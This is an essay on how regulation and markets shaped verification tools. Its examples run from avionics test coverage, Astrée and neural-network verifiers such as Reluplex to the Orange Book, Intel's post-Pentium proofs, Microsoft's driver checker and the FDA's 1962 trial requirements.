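Engineers write their tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests ran. If the tests never reach some part of the code, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code serves no purpose. At Level C, the tests must run every statement at least once. At Level B, every decision must also come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

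Suppose the software should deploy a jet's thrust reversers, which slow it after landing, only if the pilot has pulled the lever (A) and either the wheels are carrying the aircraft's weight (B) or they are spinning (C). The decision is "A and (B or C)", and four tests are enough:

| Test | A: lever pulled | B: weight on wheels | C: wheels spinning | Reversers deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | true | true | false | yes |
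| FTF | false | true | false | no |
| TFF | true | false | false | no |
| TFT | true | false | true | yes |

TTF and FTF differ only in the lever and give different results, which shows that the lever affects the result. TTF and TFF show the same for weight, and TFF and TFT show it for wheel spin. That takes four tests, while testing every combination would take eight. The saving grows quickly as conditions are added. According to LDRA, a company that sells coverage tools, a decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, against 2^n for every combination. Ten conditions need at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

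The smaller set can miss mistakes. If the programmer forgets the brackets and writes "A and B or C", a language such as C evaluates the "and" first, so the reversers deploy whenever the wheels are spinning, even if the pilot hasn't touched the lever. All four tests still pass, and they achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code. Only the two combinations with the lever untouched and the wheels spinning reveal the mistake. A tester who happened to choose FFT instead of FTF would have caught it, and that set also achieves full MC/DC for the intended decision.

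Working out these pairs by hand for thousands of decisions would be very tedious. A coverage tool inserts instructions that record the value of every condition while the tests run, then reports which conditions still lack a pair. DO-178B gave companies a reason to buy such tools, and by the time the FAA published a study of them, there were enough products to list in a directory.

*A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst and Veerhusen) reported a survey in which many developers called the requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant, and blamed part of the trouble on how little information was available. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), written by a team from NASA, the FAA, Boeing and the avionics company Rockwell Collins, tried to provide that information nine years after the rule appeared.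 It gave certification staff a five-step way to check a developer's claim of compliance without a tool.

The coverage requirement is a fairly clear case of a rule creating a market for tools. Companies could not easily avoid it, it called for something engineers could calculate, and few programmers outside safety-critical work would have paid for such tools. But coverage tools measure how thorough the tests are. They don't locate the cause of a fault, and as the missing brackets show, they can give a faulty program a perfect score.

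### Checking the tools

A coverage tool is software too, and may have faults. Under DO-178, a developer who relies on a tool's output without checking it some other way has to qualify the tool, meaning produce evidence that it is dependable enough for that use. The amount of evidence required depends on the harm the tool could do. A program that generates flight code can introduce a fault into the aircraft, so it needs nearly the same care as the flight software. A coverage tool can only fail to detect a fault, so under DO-178B the developer had to show only that it met its stated requirements in normal use. Alongside DO-178C, RTCA published DO-330, a separate document on tool qualification that defines five levels.

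Tools can apply MC/DC differently even though the rule sounds exact, and the FAA study has an appendix on its variations. In a decision such as "(A and B) or (A and C)", the condition A appears twice and neither appearance can change without the other, so the strict definition is impossible to satisfy and a tool has to use a looser one. Two sound tools could therefore disagree about the same program. The study also tested three products, identified only as Tools X, Y and Z. Markets for compliance tools tend not to produce this kind of outside check on their own.

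Vendors now sell qualification evidence along with their tools. Indes' *Astrée Sound Static code Analyzer*, a reseller's page for a proof tool that Airbus helped to develop, advertises kits that "simplify and automate the qualification process". A kit saves each customer from repeating the same work, but it also means that the seller prepares much of the evaluation of its own product. The aircraft maker still has to run the kit and satisfy the regulator.

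### Proof at Airbus

Tests cover only the inputs somebody tries. Static analysis examines code without running it, and a sound static analyser covers every possible run. Researchers at the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris developed one such analyser, Astrée, which looks for run-time errors in C programs, such as dividing by zero, reading past the end of a list, or producing a number too large for the space reserved for it. An error of the last kind led to the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996.

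Astrée uses abstract interpretation, which replaces exact values with simplified descriptions such as ranges. If x lies between 0 and 10, then x + 5 lies between 5 and 15, so a single check shows that dividing by x + 5 is safe for every such x. The range always includes every value that could occur, so the analyser misses no error of the kinds it covers, but it may raise false alarms. For example, if x lies between −10 and 10, the divisor x × x + 1 is never below 1, but an analyser that treats the two x's as unrelated numbers calculates a range from −99 to 101. That range includes zero, so the analyser reports a possible division by zero.

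Engineers have to investigate every alarm, so even a small rate of false alarms could take years of work on a program of several hundred thousand lines. The Airbus engineers Souyris and Delmas, in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, wanted no false alarms. Astrée's designers got close by specialising it for flight-control code. According to the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019), they added exact mathematics for constructs common in that code and rare elsewhere, such as certain digital filters.

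The static analyzer Astrée grew out of Daedalus, a European research project whose members included Airbus, universities and two software companies, AbsInt and Polyspace. Mauborgne, in *ASTRÉE*, dates the informal start to December 2001, on a sample of about 10,000 lines of avionics code. By November 2003, according to ENS's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, the tool could prove in 80 minutes on an ordinary PC that the A340's primary flight-control software, 132,000 lines of C, was free of run-time errors. AbsInt, which sells Astrée, says Airbus France has used it since 2003, including on the A380. The tool later handled programs of more than a million lines.

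Nothing in DO-178B required a proof like this. It mentioned formal methods only among the alternatives a company could try to justify. The research was publicly funded, and Cousot, Cousot and colleagues credit a French national programme for software technology. Airbus supplied real code and engineers to try the tool on it, and was also a customer. Cousot (2007) listed flight-control programs growing from 20,000 lines in an early aircraft to a million in the A380, and testing on that scale was becoming unaffordable. Airbus would have had this problem under any regulator, but the certification rules made it worse by adding greatly to the cost of testing. That seems to have been their main contribution to Astrée.

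In 2011, eight years after the A340 proof, RTCA published its *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (DO-333), which sets out which objectives change, and what may take their place, when a developer uses formal methods. A company can count a proof towards some objectives that would otherwise need tests. It still has to run tests on the real hardware, because a proof about source code doesn't cover the computer that executes it. A proof that the program never divides by zero also doesn't show that it flies the aircraft properly.

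Astrée was also hard to extend to other kinds of software. The original tool covered programs that run in one fixed cycle. The French research agency ANR funded a successor, AstréeA, for software in which several tasks share a processor and interrupt one another, and Airbus supplied a typical program of 1.6 million lines. After four years the prototype could analyse the whole program, "albeit with many alarms", and the researchers sought funding to continue.

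### A neural network for avoiding collisions

Airliners carry a system that warns pilots of approaching aircraft. Its planned successor, ACAS X, has a drone version called ACAS Xu, which advises the aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports that it is "clear of conflict". Engineers first built ACAS Xu as a lookup table from sensor readings to advice. According to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the table took up more than two gigabytes, a concern for certified aircraft computers, and 45 small neural networks could replace it in under three megabytes.

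Each collision-avoidance network has 300 hidden units and five inputs, including the other aircraft's distance, direction and speed. Developers had tested the approach in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network responds to a continuous range of inputs, so a dangerous answer could lie between two tested points. MC/DC would help little, because the network's behaviour comes from its weights and the code contains hardly any decisions to cover. So Katz and colleagues at Stanford built a verifier called Reluplex.

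Each unit in these networks adds up its weighted inputs, then passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. Without this on/off switch, the whole network would be a set of linear equations, which computers solve easily. With it, a solver may have to consider each unit both on and off, so every unit doubles the number of cases. 300 units give 2^300 combinations, a number with 91 digits. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), a follow-up, describes this exponential growth as the limit on the whole approach.

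Reluplex tries to avoid splitting into cases until it has to. The paper's own small example has one input, x, two hidden units and one output. One unit receives x, the other receives −x, and the output is the sum of what they pass on. Can an input between 0 and 1 produce an output between 0.5 and 1? Reluplex sets everything to zero and repairs one violation at a time:

1. The output is too low, so it becomes 0.5.
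2. The output must equal the sum of what the units pass on, so the first unit must pass on 0.5.
3. A unit that passes on 0.5 must have received 0.5, so x is 0.5.
4. The second unit then receives −0.5 and passes on zero, which agrees with everything else.

The answer is yes, at x = 0.5, and the solver found it without checking the on and off cases separately for each unit. On larger networks, the repairs can keep undoing one another. After repairing the same unit five times, Reluplex splits on it, assuming first that the unit is on and then that it is off. It drops either case as soon as it finds a contradiction. Each assumption also narrows the possible values of other units. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about a tenth of the units, all the rest were settled.

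To prove a safety property, the user has Reluplex search for an input that violates it. If none exists, the property holds for the entire range of inputs, up to rounding error. The team used this method to prove that 42 of the networks never report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and close, within the ranges the property specified. The proofs took about eight hours for one version of that property and three and a half for another. A property about distant, slower aircraft took more than four and a half days and 1.5 million splits for 41 networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on four more. On eight simple problems with a four-hour limit, the best general-purpose solver solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight, each in 93 seconds or less.

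One of the failed properties stated that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advice when the intruder is distant and slow. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but the team decided that the specification was at fault and the networks were behaving acceptably, because they were designed to favour repeating their previous advice. In another case, Reluplex found an input where a network contradicted the lookup table, confirming a discrepancy seen in simulations. The team planned to fix this by retraining the network. A verifier of this kind can find the exact input that goes wrong, but the network has no faulty line of code for an engineer to correct.

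Katz and colleagues also acknowledged that their verifier did not guarantee that every proof was correct. It used ordinary rounded arithmetic for speed, with checks that kept the errors small.

No regulation required Reluplex. Intel paid for part of the work, and the authors thanked an FAA official for comments, but they chose the problem because they thought nobody could certify the networks without the kind of proof Reluplex provides. The prospect of certification gave them a real system to work on and a precise idea of success, which is more than a general call for trustworthy AI would have given them.

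### Verifiers in 2026

Researchers have held an annual competition for neural network verifiers since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, from a team at the University of Illinois, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It calculates bounds for every unit at once on a graphics processor, much as Astrée calculates ranges for variables, and splits the problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose to settle it. The competition still includes the ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Earlier attempts to solve some of them ran for days without finishing.

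The runner-up, Vibecheck, scored nearly as well. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It solved 3,108 problems, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it, compared with 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the fourth-place tool. If an AI assistant can help two people come close to the best academic verifier, the work needed to build such tools has fallen sharply without a mandate.

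The competition also tests the verifiers, as qualification does for coverage tools. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. The organisers know the answers to some problems in advance, and other problems contain violations that ordinary searches tend to miss. The organisers hope eventually to require each verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

The sizes vary enormously, and a parameter count means little unless one also knows how many inputs the proof has to cover:

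| Network | Parameters | What the verifier has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Paraphrases within a given range get the same label |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Safe advice across wide ranges of speed, distance and direction |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | A tiny change to every pixel doesn't alter the label |
| Collins Aerospace maintenance networks | 60,000 to 262,000 | Estimates of a part's remaining life stay stable and plausible |
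| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to one or more pixels don't alter the label |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | No comparable proof |

VGG-16 can be verified because its test problems allow only small changes to particular images, which leaves most units fixed on or off. Even on six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 checks within 1,000 seconds each. Training for provability also reduces accuracy. The most accurate of the six labelled about 85 per cent of small colour images correctly, and the verifier could guarantee correct labels under slight changes for only 60 per cent.

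Of these networks, the vision transformers are the most similar to a large language model, since both use the transformer design. The competition versions have two or three layers, and their makers replaced a standard component to make verification easier. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, has more than two million times as many parameters as these versions and more than a thousand times as many as VGG-16. Some newer models with public weights have about a trillion parameters. Ladner and colleagues cite a September 2026 preprint, by the group behind one of the competing tools, on extending these methods to large GPT models, so the gap may narrow.

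The sentence classifier is further from the problem of chatbot safety than it looks. It is meant to recognise, for example, when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers only the tiny classifier that reads the list. The property covers a box around the lists for paraphrases the researchers generated, so a wording they never thought of may fall outside it. Proving something about the language model's own answers would require a formula that defines a bad answer, and the World Economic Forum group ran into the same difficulty with advice on weapons.

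### Europe's guidance on machine learning

Regulators have begun to write the rules that Reluplex anticipated. In a joint report, EASA and Daedalean, a company developing neural networks for aircraft, introduced "learning assurance", which extends the discipline of DO-178 to the data and training that produce a network. EASA published a second issue of its AI guidance in March 2024 and formally proposed detailed specifications in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a further proposal, planned for 2026, would apply these specifications to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a third issue of the guidance for comment, covering systems that operate with no human present.

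In a September paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggested asking applicants how they know that a model keeps working on new data and withstands disturbances. The paper does not specify a tool they must use. For AI tools that aviation companies use in their own work, it keeps the existing principle that a tool needs qualification if people rely on its output unchecked, but may not if somebody fully and independently checks that output.

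EASA has also sponsored research on how applicants could produce this evidence, including methods for measuring robustness and judging whether training data are representative. It worked with Collins Aerospace on a 2023 report about formal methods for learning assurance. Collins, which needs approval for its products, contributed the maintenance networks to the competition and hopes they will draw researchers towards aviation's problems. But most of the funding for the competition and its organisers comes from software companies and from military and civilian research agencies in the United States and Germany. So far, the expected rules have influenced which problems researchers work on more than they have brought in funding.

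Large language models appear in EASA's September paper once, in a list of emerging technologies for discussion at a conference in Cologne.

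## Secure computers and processor chips

An aircraft maker cannot sell its planes without its regulator's approval. The US Defense Department had less power over computer companies in the 1980s, because a company could still sell a machine the department rejected to banks, universities and most other customers. The department still tried to use its purchasing to get mathematically proved security into commercial computers. About ten years later Intel, which was under no such requirement, lost hundreds of millions of dollars over a fault in one chip and then made proof a routine part of its design work.

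### A definition of security

In the 1960s computers began to serve many people at once, so a user with no security clearance might share a machine with someone working on secret files. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997) report in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* that when the military sent teams to break into such machines, serious attempts always seemed to succeed. In 1972 a panel of experts told the Air Force that it was losing $100 million a year because it could not safely keep files with different levels of secrecy on one computer.

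In *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question*, Schafer recalls break-in tests by his employer, the System Development Corporation (SDC). The testers found repaired systems easier to penetrate the second time because the patches had opened new holes. No single client could afford to have all the flaws corrected, and there was little customer demand for computer makers to do so.

Roger Schell, an Air Force major, thought a computer might survive an attack only because the attackers lacked skill. He proposed a security kernel, a small program that would check every request for data and that engineers could examine completely. To prove a kernel was secure, engineers first needed a definition of "secure". David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the Mitre Corporation, a government-funded research body, supplied one with two main rules. The "no read up" rule stops a user cleared for secret files from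 opening top-secret ones. The "no write down" rule stops a program that is reading a secret file from writing to an unclassified one. The military trusted cleared people not to copy secrets into ordinary files, but it couldn't trust a program, which might copy them while doing its advertised job.

Bell and LaPadula then proved by induction that, under these rules, a computer stays secure through any number of operations if it starts in a secure state and every permitted operation leads from one secure state to another. An evaluator could therefore check each kind of operation once, without imagining every attack.

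The definition missed some leaks. Suppose a top-secret program and an unclassified program can both read the same unclassified file, and the computer blocks changes to a file while another program is reading it. The top-secret program can open the file to signal a 1 and leave it closed to signal a 0. The unclassified program reads the signal by trying to write to the file and noting whether the computer blocks it. Both programs have obeyed the rules, but the secret has leaked one bit at a time. Designers found they could slow such leaks, called covert channels, but could not remove them all.

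In 1985, John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory claimed that Bell and LaPadula's theorem also held for an imaginary computer that answered any request by lowering every user and file to the lowest security level. MacKenzie and Pottinger consider it controversial whether this refutes the model. Either way, an evaluator who accepted a proof still had to judge whether it used a good definition of security.

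### The Orange Book and its top class

The department published its evaluation criteria on 15 August 1983 and reissued them with a few changes as a departmental standard in December 1985. People called them the Orange Book, after the colour of the cover. According to the official text in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Rainbow Books*, a directive required the whole department to use them. The National Security Agency had a centre, later named the National Computer Security Center, that evaluated the products.

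*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) counts the evaluations completed between 1984 and 1998. Some products appear more than once because their makers submitted new versions.

| Class | Main addition | Evaluations completed |
|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal protection | none listed |
| C1 | Users control who can open their files | 1 |
| C2 | Records of who did what; no old data left in new files | 32 |
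| B1 | Secrecy labels, with rules on reading up and writing down | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the specification fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | A formal proof of that fit, using an approved tool | 4 |

An A1 product had the same security functions as a B3 product, so the buyer paid extra only for more evidence that the product was secure. A1 required developers to write a formal specification of the design and prove that it agreed with the security model, but not to prove that the code agreed with the specification. Early drafts had a higher class, A2, that required proof of the code, but the final version replaced it with some speculation about what might come after A1.

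The reason was the amount of skilled labor that code verification took. In one of the few completed code proofs, for a program of just over 4,000 lines, specialists had each verified two to six lines a day, and fewer than 200 people could do the work. Honeywell's Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP), the first A1 system, had about 20,000 lines that mattered to security. At that rate, one specialist would have needed 13 to 40 years to verify them.

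Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who had built one of the best-known automated theorem provers, called the compromise a "travesty of mathematical proof". They particularly distrusted projects in which one team wrote the code and another wrote the specification. Peter Neumann of SRI, a research institute in California, defended the compromise, arguing that a proof of the code would be worthless if the specification was wrong, and that by the time anyone had proved a whole system, the vendor would be three or four releases ahead.

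Both had a point, but SDC's early experience favoured Boyer and Moore. Its programmers finished before its specification writers, who ended up deriving the formal specification from the finished code. A proof about a specification written that way can do little to improve the program. The military had also asked for proof without defining it, and its 1976 contract for a secure message network led to a court fight over the meaning of "formal specification". The Pentagon cancelled the network in 1982, when it was more than two years late, in favour of a design based on ordinary encryption.

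### What the rule did for the tools

The centre approved three sets of verification tools, which were Gypsy (from the University of Texas at Austin), the Hierarchical Development Methodology, or HDM (from SRI), and the Formal Development Methodology (from SDC). Each let a developer write a specification in a formal language and helped to prove statements about it. Government agencies interested in computer security had helped to fund the tools, largely before the Orange Book existed. HDM, for instance, came out of a project to design a provably secure operating system, which SRI started in 1973 with money from the National Security Agency. The rule was supposed to bring users to tools that research funding had produced.

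Approval had drawbacks. Developers of approved tools had to convert them to run on Multics, the shared mainframe system the centre used, just as computing was moving to desktop machines. The tools also became subject to export controls, which limited who could see or use them. Stephen Walker, the Pentagon official who had done most to set up the centre, complained that "without actually advancing the technology at all, they basically submerged it". He had wanted the centre to be more open, so he was not neutral, but the conversion work and the export controls are documented.

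The tools were also poor. Honeywell's engineers found them slow and hard to use, and often had to analyse the SCOMP specification by hand because the software could not process all of it. The National Computer Security Center addressed tool quality directly in its *Guidelines for Formal Verification Systems* (1989), written for tool vendors, but by then few companies were still trying for an A1 rating.

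SDC's Blacker, a set of devices to protect the Defense Data Network, was the best example of the rule improving engineering. Work began in 1984, and this time the company taught its programmers the formal notation and trained the mathematicians on the programming tools. The mathematicians also had to check the design documents and later the code, and they found problems early. They wrote and proved each specification about three times before they got the level of detail right. Blacker reached A1 in 1991, after a five-year evaluation. The proof did not cover its encryption, because SDC judged that proving the encryption as well was beyond the state of the art.

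The approved tools had few direct users after that, but the research behind them continued. SRI followed HDM with a prover called PVS, which researchers later used on hardware. Boyer and Moore's prover, which SRI had relied on in its early security work, led to a system called ACL2, which soon had a customer in the chip industry.

### Why so few customers came

Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP and never broke even. When it planned a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would add at most 5 per cent to the market for a B3 product. The company stopped its formal work and aimed for B3.

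Digital Equipment Corporation went further. Karger, Zurko and colleagues describe its kernel in *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*. The kernel divided one of the company's VAX computers into isolated virtual machines, while letting customers keep using Digital's standard operating systems and their existing programs. The developers worked in a locked room, with the development computer in a second locked room inside it, to stop anyone from planting a hidden way in. They had a prototype running by 1984, began full trials with outside users in late 1989, and were confident that the kernel could earn an A1 rating, but Digital cancelled it in 1990.

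Lipner was the manager who made that decision, and he says there were too few customers. Some of his colleagues disagreed. But the project had taken so long that the hardware it ran on was slow and expensive compared with newer VAX models. To save time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way to connect local computers, and this omission annoyed potential buyers. The team had also built a shared system for a market that was moving to individual workstations. Export controls would have hampered sales even to close NATO allies. Digital had plans to fix the technical problems but did not expect sales to repay the cost.

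MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in which proof and evaluation took years, making the products expensive and out of date. Purchasing officers bought something cheaper and newer, and the lost sales raised the price of each unit. The Defense Department's own buyers contributed by putting strong security requirements in requests for proposals, then weakening or waiving them. A directive ordering the whole department to use the criteria could not make each office choose an A1 product over a faster, cheaper alternative.

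Buyers outside the military had even less reason to choose a system built on the rules. Banks worried more about someone altering their records than reading them, and few civilian organisations sorted their staff and files into levels of clearance. Even some military users found that such a system got in their way. In an experiment with secure electronic messages, one was almost unusable.

The government eventually asked for less. A 1987 policy, promoted with the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies handling national security information to use C2 products. The policy worked in that most large vendors submitted their ordinary operating systems for evaluation, and the number of evaluations rose sharply in the 1990s. Lipner thinks it is an open question whether vendors would have added the C2 features anyway. Evaluators also demanded much more design documentation than the Orange Book seemed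 to require at C2 and B1. Companies hired people to write it for the evaluators, and their own programmers did not use it.

Passing evaluation did not make the products noticeably harder to attack. According to Lipner, by the late 1990s independent researchers were finding security holes in commercial software, and evaluated products fared no better than others. In 2014 the American successor to the evaluation scheme dropped broad evaluations of operating systems as not worth the money. Lipner concludes that government was too small a market to change how companies built their products. A requirement without enough buyers could still get vendors to add inexpensive features and produce a handful of proofs, but it could not support a market in which companies kept improving the tools, because nobody sold enough proved systems to pay for them.

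### The Pentium division bug

Intel's Pentium processor, introduced in 1993, divided numbers using a version of long division in base 4. At each step, the chip chose the next digit of the answer, subtracted that digit times the divisor from the remainder, and moved on one place. It saved time by looking up the digit in a table, using only the first few bits of the divisor and of the remainder.

Such a rough method can be exact because the digits may be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. If the chip chooses a digit that is slightly too high, a later negative digit corrects it, much as a shopper can pay £3 by handing over £4 and taking £1 back. But the later digits can add or subtract at most 2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 and so on, which comes to two-thirds of one unit in the current place. Each digit must therefore leave a remainder no larger than two-thirds of the divisor.

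Five of the 1,066 entries in the table should have contained 2 but contained 0. When a division reached one of them, the chip subtracted nothing where it should have subtracted twice the divisor. That left a remainder too large for later digits to correct. For example, dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 should give about 1.33382, but the Pentium gave 1.33374.

Most divisions never used the missing entries. Intel estimated that about one in nine billion random divisions would give a wrong answer. A tester would need about 27 billion random divisions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one mistake. A finished Pentium could do these in a few hours, but engineers want to find faults before they manufacture a chip, when they have only a simulation of it. If the simulation ran a million times slower than the chip, even nine billion divisions would take nearly 200 years.

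Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, noticed the fault in 1994 while doing calculations with prime numbers. Intel had already found it that year but had not told its customers. It first offered replacements only to people who could show they needed them. Customers were furious, lawsuits followed, and in December IBM stopped shipping computers with the chip. Intel then agreed to replace any affected Pentium on request. *The Math That Makes Technology Trustworthy*, an article in the consultancy Booz Allen's magazine, puts the cost at about $475 million and says that formal methods increasingly became a valued part of engineering afterwards.

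Proof suited this fault very well. The two-thirds limit gives an exact condition for every entry in the table, so a computer can check them all without doing any division. Within about two years, several groups of researchers had shown that their verification tools would catch the error. AMD, Intel's main rival, had not suffered a loss itself, but after seeing Intel's, it hired Moore and his colleagues to prove with ACL2 that the division program in its own new processor was correct.

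Intel had been researching automated verification since about 1990, but the bug made the expense much easier to justify. One of the main methods was symbolic simulation. An ordinary simulator computes a circuit's outputs for particular 0s and 1s, while a symbolic simulator takes unknowns, such as *a* and *b*, and works out a formula for each output. The tool then compares each formula with the one in the specification, so a single run covers every value of *a* and *b*.

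Bob Bentley, who managed the checking of the Pentium 4, reported in 2001 that formal verification had found more than 100 errors in the design, about 20 of which Intel's other checks would probably have missed. Two were rare arithmetic faults of the same general kind as the division bug. In 2009 Roope Kaivola and colleagues at Intel reported that they had used proof as the main way of checking the Core i7's execution cluster, the part that carries out arithmetic and logical operations, and had dropped the usual coverage-driven testing there entirely. The work took about 20 person-years. At $250,000 per engineer per year, that would be $5 million, or about 1 per cent of the cost of the Pentium recall.

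Unlike the Defense Department, Intel did not have to persuade anyone to pay more for a proved chip. It made so many chips of each design that it could spread the cost of the proof across them, and it would pay for any mistake itself. It could also improve its tools from one processor to the next, because no outside body had approved a particular version of them.

A loss tends to draw attention to the kind of fault that caused it, though. Arithmetic has an exact specification and a wrong answer is easy to demonstrate, so customers could hold Intel to account. In January 2018, researchers disclosed the Spectre and Meltdown weaknesses, which let a program infer protected data by timing how long memory took to respond. They affected many modern processors, including Intel's. Military researchers had worried about such covert channels in the 1970s. Proofs that a chip adds and divides correctly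 do not show whether it has these weaknesses.

### Microsoft's driver checker

Microsoft faced a different version of Intel's problem, because other companies wrote many of the drivers that made Windows crash. A driver is a program that lets an operating system control a device such as a printer or network card. Drivers run with so much privilege that one mistake can crash the whole computer, and users usually blamed Windows.

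Around 2000 Thomas Ball and Sriram Rajamani at Microsoft Research began a project called SLAM, which became Static Driver Verifier. Their tool checks a driver's code against rules for dealing with Windows. One rule is that a driver must not release a lock it does not hold. A lock stops two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. The tool reduces the driver to a much simpler program that tracks only whether the driver holds the lock, then searches every path through that program for a violation.

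The real driver might take the lock only if a certain flag is set, and later release it only if the same flag is set. The simplified program leaves out the flag, so it appears to release a lock it never took. The tool checks this suspicious path against the real code, finds it impossible, adds the flag to the simplified program and searches again. If a path is possible, the tool gives the programmer the steps that lead to the mistake. It therefore helps with debugging as well as verification, which neither the Orange Book's proofs nor the aircraft industry's coverage tools quite did.

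Microsoft included the verifier in the kit it gave to driver developers in the mid-2000s. Starting with Windows Server 2012, it required companies seeking certification for their server drivers to run the tool and submit the results. By then engineers had used it on real drivers for years and knew roughly what it could and could not find. The requirement spread an existing tool to companies that might otherwise have skipped it, since Microsoft bore much of the blame when their drivers failed.

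Much of the difference from A1 comes from the order of events. The Defense Department approved tools that were still slow and incomplete, made them hard to obtain, and relied on a market that never grew large enough to support better ones. Microsoft had a working tool before it had a rule, and it gave the tool away. Because it had designed the interface that drivers use, Microsoft could also write exact rules for correct behaviour, which most regulators can't do.

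Microsoft has since dropped Static Driver Verifier from its driver kit and now recommends CodeQL, which searches code for patterns of error but does not try to prove that a driver obeys a rule on every path. Microsoft could make this change with a new release, whereas the better crash dummy had to wait for a change in the regulations. But Microsoft could just as easily switch to a tool that offers less assurance.

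## Medicine trials and cosmetics without animal tests

Microsoft's certification rule required driver makers to use a tool that engineers had been trying out for years. Similarly, in 1962 the US Congress required drug companies to prove that their medicines work, using a method researchers had used since the 1940s. The European Union instead set dates after which cosmetics companies could no longer rely on animal tests, and it kept to them whether or not anyone had found a replacement.

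### Controlled trials before 1962

A patient who recovers after taking a drug might have recovered without it. A controlled trial therefore compares treated patients with similar patients who go without. Randomised trials assign the drug by chance, because doctors left to choose tend to give a promising treatment to their healthier patients. Amstat News (2026), the American Statistical Association's magazine, dates modern drug statistics from 1946, when the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill tested the antibiotic streptomycin against tuberculosis. The government historian Junod explains in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* that Britain could not afford enough of the drug for everyone, and that the shortage justified allocating it at random.

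After six months, 4 of the 55 patients on streptomycin had died, against 14 of the 52 who had only bed rest. If the drug had no effect, a difference this large in its favour would occur by chance less than once in a hundred trials. Many of the treated patients later relapsed as their bacteria became resistant, so the six-month result did not hold over the long term.

No law required Hill's trial, and most drug companies didn't copy it. One expert estimated in 1951 that 45 per cent of clinical trials had no control group. At Senate hearings that began in 1958, the pharmacologist Louis Lasagna said adequately controlled comparisons of drugs were "almost impossible to find". The chief counsel of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later recalled that a company would give a doctor some samples and submit his reply as scientific evidence: "I tried it out on eight patients and they all got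 along fine."

The FDA could do little about this. A 1938 law, passed after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, required companies to submit evidence that their drugs were safe, but not that they worked. Companies could start selling a drug if the agency had not responded within 60 days.

### Eight years to define a phrase

In 1961 doctors discovered that thalidomide, a popular sedative in Europe, caused severe birth defects. Thalidomide worked as a sedative, so a requirement to prove effect would not have stopped it. But the scandal ended years of argument in Congress over a drug bill, which passed almost immediately as the 1962 amendments. The amendments removed automatic approval after 60 days and required "substantial evidence" that a drug has its claimed effect, from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts.

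"Substantial evidence" is a fairly weak legal standard. Junod attributes the law's strength to its wording about methods, which was a last-minute compromise. The industry did not fully appreciate the significance of this wording, but a government lawyer saw it at once and remarked that the language "gives us all kinds of power".

Congress had not defined the phrase, and for several years companies learned what the FDA wanted mainly from its rejection letters. The agency issued a definition in September 1969, lost in court because it had not invited comments first, and reissued it in May 1970. A study now had to include:

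1. A clear statement of its objectives.
2. A way of choosing patients who really had the condition, assigning them to groups with as little bias as possible, and keeping the groups comparable in age, sex, severity of illness and other drugs taken.
3. An account of how the investigators observed and recorded results, and how they limited bias in patients and observers.
4. A comparison with no treatment, a placebo, another active treatment or historical records.
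5. A summary of how they analysed the data.

The rule left most details to the investigator. It did not require randomisation, but investigators could not rely on uncontrolled studies alone.

The drug makers' association sued again and lost in *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson* (1970), decided by the federal district court in Delaware. Judge Latchum called the criteria minimal requirements for any valid objective study. The association had already told the FDA that there was "very little dispute" about the principles as guidance for current and future trials. It mainly objected to applying them to drugs already on sale. The drug makers largely accepted the science, whereas the carmakers who later successfully challenged the crash dummy could point to experts who thought it unfit for its purpose.

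### The review of older drugs

The amendments also covered drugs that the FDA had approved since 1938 on safety alone. The agency hired the National Research Council in 1966, and 30 panels of six experts reviewed about 4,000 formulations from 237 companies. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Organized Collections*, the panels used the makers' submissions, the FDA's files and the medical literature, and judged each claim separately. They rated about 7 per cent of the drugs ineffective and gave most an intermediate rating, such as "probably effective" or "possibly effective".

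Companies then had to back those drugs with trials that met the new definition. A company needed positive results from at least two clinical studies to avoid losing approval without a hearing. By the end of 1971 the FDA had dealt with dozens of requests for hearings and had not found any company's data good enough to justify one.

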